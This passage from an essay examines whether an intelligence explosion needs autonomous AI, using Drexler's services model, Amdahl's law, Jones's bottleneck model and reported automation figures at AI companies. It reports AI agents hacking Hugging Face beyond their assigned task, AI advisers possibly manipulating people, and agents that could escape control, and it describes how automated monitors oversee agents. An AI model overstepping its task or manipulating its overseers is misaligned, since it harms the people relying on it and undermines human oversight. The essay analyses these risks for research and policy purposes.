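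These models therefore assume full automation and cannot show that an explosion requires it. The assumption keeps the mathematics simple, because all the labour then grows with the software. If people still did even a small share of the tasks, the overall speed would depend on how often the machines had to wait for them.

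## AI services that improve AI without independent agents

A company could automate all of its research without putting an independent machine in charge of it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that recursive improvement does not need an independent agent. Writers on the intelligence explosion have often pictured such an agent, a single AI system that acts in the world, pursues goals and rewrites itself. Drexler thinks this picture has made people complacent, because anyone who finds a self-rewriting agent far-fetched may conclude that very fast AI-driven progress is too.

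### How services could do the research

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. His favourite example is translation. The system takes in a text, returns it in another language, and then stops. It might use a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry to help it translate, and still have no plans for the world. Drexler calls such tasks bounded, meaning they have a limited purpose and use limited time and resources.

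AI research consists of separate tasks. One program might propose designs for a neural network, another might write the code, and others might run the training, build tests and look for faults. Together, these programs can help improve AI without any one of them being able to do every task or improve itself. For example, the design program might find a network that learns from half as much data. Developers could then use that network to train a better coding program, which would make the next round of designs quicker to build and test.

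When Drexler wrote, researchers had already automated some of this work with software that searched for better network designs, training algorithms and settings. People still had to define the range of possibilities to search, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He argues that if AI can gradually take over every human task, it can gradually take over the rest of AI research, because that research consists of human tasks. This conclusion depends mostly on the premise that AI can take over every human task, which Drexler assumes rather than proves. But progress can speed up without full automation, since even narrow tools help people test their ideas faster, including ideas for better tools.

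Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that can together do nearly any task, including developing new services. If a client wants something that no existing system can do, the development services build one that can. The collection as a whole then has general intelligence, even if no single system in it does. Drexler suggests that people find this hard to imagine because a person learns and works with the same brain. AI developers routinely separate learning from working by training a model and then releasing a version that can run unchanged.

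### Agents as products

Drexler does not deny that people could build powerful agents, or that some will want to. He regards agents, such as the software that drives a car, as things an automated research system could produce, not as parts it needs.

His main reason is that a system would have to be very good at developing AI before it could turn itself into a superintelligence, and its owners could use that skill in their ordinary research straight away. They would gain little by putting the whole process inside one self-modifying machine, where they could not test the parts separately, replace a bad one or compare rival designs. Central development also has an advantage over self-modification because it can pool experience. For example, a carmaker can learn from the millions of miles its fleet drives in a day and then send the improved software to every car.

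This is a good argument that an explosion does not need a self-modifying agent. Drexler's prediction of many specialised systems has held up less well. He expected substantially distinct systems to handle translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, but the leading companies now sell general models that can attempt all three. A general model can still provide bounded services if each copy gets a limited job, so this counts against his forecast more than against his claim about agents.

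A limited task may not keep a capable system within limits. Drexler expects that optimizing a system for a task will make it more focused, because effort spent on anything else is wasted, but he allows that some combinations of components could behave unexpectedly. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face had a bounded assignment and went far outside it. Developers may therefore unintentionally build systems that act on their own initiative. This matters a great deal for safety, but it doesn't show that AI research needs such initiative.

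In his model of comprehensive AI services, Drexler separates basic research from applications. Better algorithms and training methods feed back into research, but a medical or engineering service built with them does not. Customers' use of that service produces data for improving it, but basic research can continue even if the service is not widely deployed. He considers his model compatible with research spread over many organisations or concentrated in a few.

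### Self-direction and unaided work

Autonomy can mean that an AI system has its own goals or that it works without human help. Drexler argues that recursive improvement does not require systems with their own goals. Whether it requires systems that work without human help depends mostly on how fast the improvement must be.

Drexler distinguishes three roles that people might have in automated research. They participate if they carry out steps themselves, and the work may then have to wait for them. They guide it if they set objectives and assess results. They monitor it if they watch what the systems produce and what resources they use, so they can step in when something looks dangerous. He argues that only participation has to delay the research, because people can guide and monitor it while it continues.

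Human oversight becomes harder as research gets faster. If research ran at 100 times today's pace, a weekly review meeting would have to cover nearly two years' worth of work at today's pace. Research could continue during the meeting, but reviewers would have to either skip most of the material or pause the research to catch up. Chan and colleagues add that people who are less involved in research may lose the expertise they need to identify problems. AI systems could do much of the checking, but Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

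### What human steps cost

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and each step has to wait for the one before. People still do ten days' worth of the steps at their usual speed, and machines do the rest 100 times as fast. The machines' share falls from 90 days to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times as fast. If people do only one day's worth of the steps, the project takes 1.99 days, about 50 times as fast.

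In general, let h be the share of the original time that stays at human speed, and let s be the factor by which machines speed up the rest. The whole project then speeds up by

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. S stays below 1/h however fast the machines become. If h is 10 per cent, the limit is 10, so using machines that are 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 times raises S only from 9.2 to 9.9.

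Even a ninefold speed-up would fit three years of progress into about four months, which would be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. On these assumptions, an intelligence explosion could happen with people still doing a tenth of the work, but not with people doing half, because research would then be at most twice as fast.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that people and machines never work at the same time. A company with many projects could have its staff review one while the machines worked on another, and it would then be limited by the total amount of human attention available. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't help people do their own steps faster, and that the human share stays the same. That share could fall as AI takes over more tasks, or rise if the machines produce many more results that people have to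 check. Finally, the formula assumes that the machines never have to wait for computing hardware, though they may well have to.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

A research lab would probably respond to a human bottleneck by moving people to it. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds this into a model. (He is not the Charles Jones whose equation describes the private company.) His lab has a fixed budget to divide between people, who can do every task, and machines, which can do only some. If r(j) is the output of task j, the rate of progress depends on a kind of average over all the tasks:

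R = [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ below zero

The number θ (theta) measures how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. When θ is −1, R is the harmonic mean, the same kind of average as in Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, their harmonic mean is 1. If the output of one task became infinite, the mean would rise only to 2.

Jones thinks −1 is a reasonable value for research. His earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1, although it compared contributions from people, not machines. He also points to his own field, economics, where a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced at anything like that rate.

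In Jones's main example, machines start out doing half of all research tasks and taking a third of the budget. If they became infinitely good at those tasks but took over no others, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, it would be at most 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 per cent, at most 225 times. Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In this example, however intelligent AI becomes, it must take over about half of the human tasks before progress can be ten times as fast.

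His limit of 225 is much higher than the limit of 10 in Amdahl's law because the lab can move its money between tasks. The tasks left to people used to take up a fifteenth of the budget. If all the other tasks became instantaneous and the lab didn't move its money, progress would be 15 times as fast. But the lab can spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks, which gives each of them 15 times as much labour, and 15 times 15 is 225. The table applies both formulas to other cases, with θ at −1.

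| Share of human work that AI takes over | Amdahl's law, machines 100 times as productive | Amdahl's law, upper limit | Jones, machines 100 times as productive | Jones, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 | 59 | 225 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 | 188 | 22,500 |

Jones's higher figures depend on the assumption that 15 times as much labour gets 15 times as much done. That might be roughly right for checking a large pile of results, which many people can share. It would be wrong for a decision that one committee has to make, since a committee of 150 is not faster than a committee of ten. Amdahl's law is the better guide for steps of that kind. The lab in the example also spends its former machine budget on extra staff. If it could only reassign the people it already had, the limit would be 150.

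People might end up doing only a very small share of AI research. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, observes that almost every stage of software development is digital, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without touching the physical world. In drug discovery, by contrast, somebody has to test a compound in cells, animals and people. Oettl still considers AI a tool for people who exercise judgement, not a full replacement for them. Jones also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's point that new tools may create new tasks for people. For instance, computers transformed parts of particle physics, but people continued to do a high share of the important research tasks.

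### Acceleration with a fixed number of people

A self-sustaining acceleration requires only that human labour does not grow, so people can stay involved, and Vernor Vinge's route of people working closely with computers could qualify. However, a fixed group of people tends to become a greater constraint as the workforce of machines grows.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that makes this precise. It uses three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent:

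- a is the effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, with AI's contribution to research held fixed. It is below 1 if each percentage gain gets harder to find.
- b is the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities.
- c is the effect of greater AI capabilities on the rate of improvement.

Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

If a is 0.5 and b is 1, c must be above 0.5 for acceleration to continue. If greater capability only means faster machines, then under Amdahl's law c equals the machines' share of the project's time. When people do a tenth of the work, that share starts at 90 per cent, but it falls to half once the machines are nine times as fast and to 8 per cent at 100 times. Acceleration would stop when the machines were nine times as fast, because beyond that people's work would take up most of the project's time, and faster machines would not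 shorten it. If people did 1 per cent of the work, acceleration would continue until the machines were 99 times as fast.

So the human share has to keep falling if the acceleration is to last, but it could keep falling without ever reaching zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automation bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

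### Whether agents would win anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen argued against relying on passive tools in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives answers and leaves people to act on them. Branwen argued that agents would beat tools commercially because nobody has to approve and carry out each of their actions. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, which software to consult and how to adjust its own design.

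Drexler and Branwen disagree partly over what counts as agency. Drexler's services include programs that search for better network designs, and Branwen considers that kind of choosing a form of agency. Such a program chooses among thousands of options unaided, but it has no aims beyond its assignment. Branwen's point about intelligence is therefore a stronger reason to let AI make choices within research than to give it goals of its own.

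The commercial argument has since gained much support. A contributor to *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls that someone, within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's language model in June 2020, connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them. It also argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not developers intend this.

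Competition also gives companies a reason to remove people from research. Suppose two companies have machines that are 100 times as fast as people, but one keeps a tenth of the work for its staff and the other keeps a hundredth. By Amdahl's law, the second company's research is more than five times as fast as the first's. If the extra steps that the first company keeps for its staff are safety checks, they put it at a large competitive disadvantage.

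Drexler answers that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a slow human would lose. Strategic decisions leave more time, and quality counts for more. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and they can choose among them quickly if they have to. He expects senior decision-makers to keep this authority because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. This argument is fairly convincing for the decision whether to start a new generation of models. It is much less convincing for the thousands of small choices in between, such as which experiment to run next, and over a few months those choices may determine where the research goes.

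People might also hand over control because the AI itself recommends it. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best plan for using its owner's resources, which include the AI itself. The AI may be more capable than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. Drexler considers a related danger, that an AI adviser might manipulate people into taking its advice. He proposes judging each recommendation by what would happen if people followed it, so that the system gains nothing by making them more likely to accept it. He admits, though, that a competitive market may reward appealing advice over good advice. His proposal also doesn't help if the advice is honest and giving the AI more control is the fastest option.

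Drexler has since said that he never meant to dismiss concerns about agents. A comment in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he takes their importance for granted, and he warns in his report that advanced AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He and his critics therefore agree on more than it may seem from their debate. The commercial arguments make it likely that companies will build agents and give them more and more of the research, and the arithmetic shows that this would make an explosion faster. But neither rules out an explosion at a company that gives its systems bounded tasks and keeps a few people in the loop.

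### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to avoid agency. It would explain what it observes and answer questions about the world, without acting to change it. To stop agency from emerging by accident, they suggest methods such as fixing the training objective so that it does not depend on interactions with the real world, and restricting the system to questions about counterfactual situations. They worry that a system that learns from the effects of its answers might learn to use those answers to influence people.

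Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for a Scientist AI, including AI research itself, where it would help people build even smarter systems, up to superintelligence, more safely. They consider this task particularly dangerous to give to agents, presumably because an agent with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successor or use the work to escape control. They thus share Drexler's view that AI could help build superintelligence without being an independent agent. However, they avoid agents for safety reasons and don't claim that agents would be worse at the research.

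The proposal is not yet evidence that such research would be fast. A system that only answers questions needs someone or something else to write the code, start the training runs and decide what to ask next. If people did all of this, they would probably still do far more than a tenth of the work, and the speed-up would be modest. Ordinary software could take over some of it, for example by turning each proposed experiment into a training run and sending back the result. That would reduce the delays, but the system's answers would then lead to actions in the world with no person in between, and the combination might start to behave like the agent its designers wanted to avoid.

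## How far AI companies had automated their own research by late 2026

By 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still directed most of the research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. OpenAI and Google describe their use less precisely. OpenAI says that nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google says that it uses AI to some extent in almost all of its coding, technical design and work on research ideas.

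These are the companies' own claims, and we can't tell much from the amount of code about who is doing the research. A system can write four lines out of five while a person decides what the program should do and whether its results mean anything. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's claim that its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would lead us to expect.

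### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D (research and development) Automation Index, which is meant to separate AI assistance from more independent work. The index uses a scale of "automation levels" that Epoch developed. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

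Suppose a training run has produced a worse model than expected. At AL3, a researcher might tell Claude which settings to compare, look at the results and choose the next test. At AL4, she might ask it to find the fault, then review its explanation and its repair. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5 the system would have to identify the problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without anyone's involvement.

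In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research, and more than 90 per cent of the research was at AL3 or above. So in roughly two-thirds of the research, Claude did large parts of the work while people kept close control. Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any area it measured. News reports of Anthropic's post say that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the research in February, while Chan and colleagues put the figure at 1 per cent in March. Both could be right, and either way the rise took no more than six months.

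Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress. If Claude led a thousand routine tests while people chose the design of the next model, a count of tasks would overstate Claude's contribution.

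For the same reason, we can't convert the index into a speed-up. Even if 26 per cent were a share of research time, and Claude did that part instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people still directed closely, or from experiments that nobody previously had time to run.

The index also doesn't show how closely people supervise the work that Claude leads. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second automated system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reached a person.

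Staff presumably also look at the results of work they assign, so those 50 cases are not the only human check. In Drexler's terms, people at Anthropic still guide the research and often participate in it, but AI does nearly all of the step-by-step monitoring. People also decide whether the work continues. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

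### Tasks that still needed people

The best systems can now finish AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. Chan and colleagues mention an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days to complete. Cunningham and colleagues found that in the companies' published tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but have low pass rates on complex debugging.

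An optimization problem usually comes with a score, so a system can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that raise it. To fix a bug, the system first has to work out what went wrong, and it may have no way to measure whether it is getting closer. AI research involves both kinds of work, so an AI company could automate a very large number of experiments and still depend on a few people whenever the results stopped making sense.

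Many researchers expect judgement to be the last part of AI research to be automated. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants.

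Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. This counts against the view that AI cannot exercise research judgement. But the comparison tested choosing a good next step in an existing project, which is easier than deciding which project should get a year of a company's computing power. Anthropic was also evaluating its own models.

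The interviews can't be used to judge whether an intelligence explosion requires full autonomy, because the interviewers defined an explosion to participants as a process that, past a certain point, sustains itself and no longer needs human intervention. The answers are more useful for understanding how companies would get there. Seventeen participants described a gradual path from coding help to systems that make scientific discoveries, and one professor expected companies to try to remove people from the work once people became the bottleneck.

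### How much faster research had become

Public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark) makes this point and concludes that we need direct evidence from inside the companies. Until November 2026, most of that evidence came from asking staff.

Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, in a survey the company published with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times. People are not very good at judging how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and others in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*,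 which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not give the speed of AI progress, because research also needs computers and time. Anthropic estimated that its staff would have to become roughly forty times as productive to double its overall rate of progress, which is about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. Depending on which estimate is right, the same survey result could mean that AI had barely affected the pace of progress or had nearly doubled it.

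METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview employees over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup, and its best guess was that much of it came from AI's help with the research.

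The estimate is uncertain, with METR's range running from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Near the bottom of that range, little would have changed. The acceleration might also be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, where we expect AI to progress fastest. Another possibility is that Anthropic's earlier progress was greater than the data suggest. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of this.

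Still, METR's report is better evidence than the surveys because it is based on the models the research produced, not on how productive people felt. If AI did cause most of a doubling, Redwood's conversion fits the result much better than Anthropic's, unless staff had become many times more productive since the spring. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he agreed with many of the conclusions and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In the reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

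Doubling the pace of progress falls short of an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, since three years of progress would still take eighteen months. But it does suggest that AI can noticeably speed up AI research while people supervise or direct all of it. Thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That seems too much to conclude from one estimate with such a wide range, particularly since the doubling could be a one-off gain from new tools.

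### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

To tell a one-off gain from a lasting acceleration, we need to know how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimated that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or hardware if one extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

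Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × u × q > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, as in the model of the private company. The second number, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The third, q, is the number of points that a company gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. (The factor of 2.7 comes from using natural logarithms.)

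Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and computing hardware have also roughly tripled. They estimate q at 6.5 from how index scores rise with training compute. The condition then becomes u > 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that value, one extra point on the index gives the company 15 per cent more research effort, which eventually makes its algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. That efficiency gain adds about one more point.

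The estimate of u's actual value starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not conclusively shown that AI benefited engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff had since reported a fourfold uplift. Productivity that rises by 9 per cent per point grows about fourfold over 16 points, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15 per cent per point, it would have grown more than ninefold.

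On these numbers, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, because each point led to only a little over half of another. It could still have sped up progress considerably. One point gained from outside the loop, such as from more hardware, would lead to about 0.56 of a point, then 0.31, then 0.18 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. If outside gains kept arriving at a steady rate, progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that would slow down if Anthropic stopped adding people and machines.

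The figure of 9 per cent per point is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and it describes how much AI helps with people's own tasks, which are only part of research. A twofold uplift would imply about 4 per cent. The survey also accompanied Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between two other models.

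But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that the benefit per point has been rising. Suppose that the first eight points each raised productivity by 3 per cent and the last eight by 15 per cent. Productivity would still have grown almost fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. A calculation over the whole period would give about the same result as for a steady 9 per cent.

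The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues mention estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so a return of 9 per cent would be enough. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort has achieved less, and r is lower. The value of q also assumes that algorithms improve as much on a fixed stock of hardware as on a growing one, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this.

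Their conclusion that progress was not yet sustaining itself is reasonable, but the calculation can't support much confidence either way. Chan and colleagues interpret it similarly and think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Better data could resolve much of this uncertainty. Companies know how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and they could measure how much research improves when staff switch to a new model.

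### Models that companies keep for themselves

AI companies can use models for this research without releasing them as products. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described two internal models. One was broadly similar to models it had already announced. The other was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal use, and Anthropic intended to use it only inside the company, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

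Internal models also change what outsiders can infer about the pace of progress. Thezvi reports that including Anthropic's more recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. He argues that with only the released models, one could still make a case that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

Some researchers expected companies to hold back their best systems. Field and colleagues asked what AI companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary by company. (The paper's abstract has a higher figure, with 17 of all 25 participants expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve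 advanced coding and research systems for internal use.)

The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company would otherwise give its competitors a tool for catching up. Limited compute, which customers and researchers have to share, came up in ten. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If so, a customer would have to pay a great deal to outbid the company's own researchers.

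Money was also the main reason participants gave for expecting companies to release such systems. In ten interviews, participants mentioned investors and the need for income, and a startup founder argued that companies that must raise another $20 billion every year have to show growing revenue. Others thought governments might stop a company from keeping such systems to itself, or that customers in other fields would find valuable uses that an AI company lacks the expertise to find.

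A company can also keep a large model to itself and use it to teach a smaller, cheaper model that it sells, a process known as distillation. Customers then pay for the research without getting the system that does it. Companies would still need revenue, but this would weaken the argument that they must release their best research systems to get it.

The interviews record opinions from 2025 and are not a poll of the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, partly through personal networks, and 25 agreed. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude helped sort the answers into them. The reasons people gave are more informative than the counts. Anthropic's internal model is evidence that at least one company has since done what many interviewees expected.

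### What rules tied to release would miss

A law that applied only when a company released a model would not cover models the company kept for itself. Suppose a company used such a model for a year to build two further generations, then sold a distilled version of the last one. Regulators would examine only that small model, at the end of the year. They would not have seen the stronger systems, how much of the research those systems had led, or whether anyone had checked their work. If research was running at twice its earlier pace, they would also have missed what would previously have been two years of progress.

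Internal systems can also do harm before any release, as the agents that hacked into Hugging Face did during an evaluation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company deploys a system internally, along with standard reports on how much research AI carries out and how fast AI is improving. They found that existing mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover how a company uses AI in its own research or do not specify what the company must measure. The rules they cite include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act.

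Without such requirements, the public mostly learns what companies choose to tell it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that this evidence may not let us detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', which would make its figures easier to check. But that is also voluntary, and it doesn't apply to companies that publish less.

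METR's study went further than the companies' own reports, but Anthropic redacted much of it, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still say publicly that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking the part of the study most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

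## The argument that AI must learn from work in the real economy

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster at well-specified tasks, many of which a computer can grade. Faster progress at those tasks may not make a model much better at work that is hard to grade, such as negotiating a contract or running a hospital. The strongest argument that an intelligence explosion requires wide deployment is that AI can become good at most work only by doing it in the real economy and learning from the results.

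Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Reed accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. But he denies that automating AI research inside data centres largely separate from the economy would soon produce superintelligence in every field. He doesn't expect AI systems there to work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company.

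### Practice and missing data

Reed starts from the premise that getting good at most things takes practice. He thinks AI's abilities are uneven because its training data are uneven. For example, AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but could not come close to practising law. Companies now add many abilities through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. If training on some tasks produced general ability, Reed would expect companies to need far fewer of these fixes.

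Reed then argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most work. The internet is full of writing about jobs, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing them. A negotiator's memoirs, for example, describe her triumphs but leave out the hundreds of small choices that led to them. He compares learning from such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because published code is the work itself. For most other work, he thinks AI is roughly where it would be in coding if the internet had never existed.

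One reply is that AI could learn from less data. People learn a new job from far fewer examples than a model needs, and better algorithms might close this gap in sample efficiency. Reed doubts that the industry has a strong record of improving it, since much of its past progress seems to have come from better data. More fundamentally, he argues that even a huge gain in sample efficiency wouldn't help where the relevant data don't exist.

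Greater sample efficiency doesn't help where there are no relevant data, but few kinds of work have none. Where some exist, a large gain in sample efficiency could matter a great deal. A new manager also starts with books, advice and other people's stories, and picks up much of the rest within months. Reed's point is much stronger for facts that nobody has written down, such as how the machines in a particular factory tend to fail. Even a very capable system could not learn those without contact with the factory or someone who worked there.

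### Goodhart's law and Hayek

Companies could try to produce the missing data with simulations. Reed first objects that an isolated lab couldn't tell whether its AI was learning the right thing from them. This applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Suppose an automated lab wants a model that can run restaurants, and tests each version on simulated customers. One change to the training makes the model a slightly better manager and raises its score by one point. Another teaches it to give away desserts, which the simulated customers love, and raises its score by five. The lab sees only the scores, so it keeps the second change. After hundreds of such choices, the score might be nearly perfect, but any real restaurant the model ran would go bankrupt. Reed calls the general result a "Goodhart Singularity", in which AI seems to approach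 superintelligence on the lab's tests but its gains don't carry over to the real world.

His evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software. The people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, so scores can be misleading even in a field where checking is fairly easy. However, AI companies relied on tests like this while their models came to write most of their code. Optimizing for an imperfect measure can still produce a lot of real progress, as long as higher scores still partly reflect real skill.

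Reed's second objection, which he considers more fundamental and more speculative, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge that a market brings together, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and shows up in what they choose to buy and sell. Reed acknowledges that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. A company that launches a new product learns what customers want by watching what they do. Before the launch, customers may not have formed a view, so there may be no fact for a simulation to copy. On this argument, a more intelligent simulator would not help, because the data do not exist yet.

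Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports a related view from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They consider synthetic data a big mistake.

The Hayekian argument is convincing as a limit on prediction, but human entrepreneurs face the same limit. They don't know what customers will want either, yet some are much better at business than others. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by comparison with people. A machine could meet that definition in business without knowing a market in advance if it learned about new markets faster than any human could.

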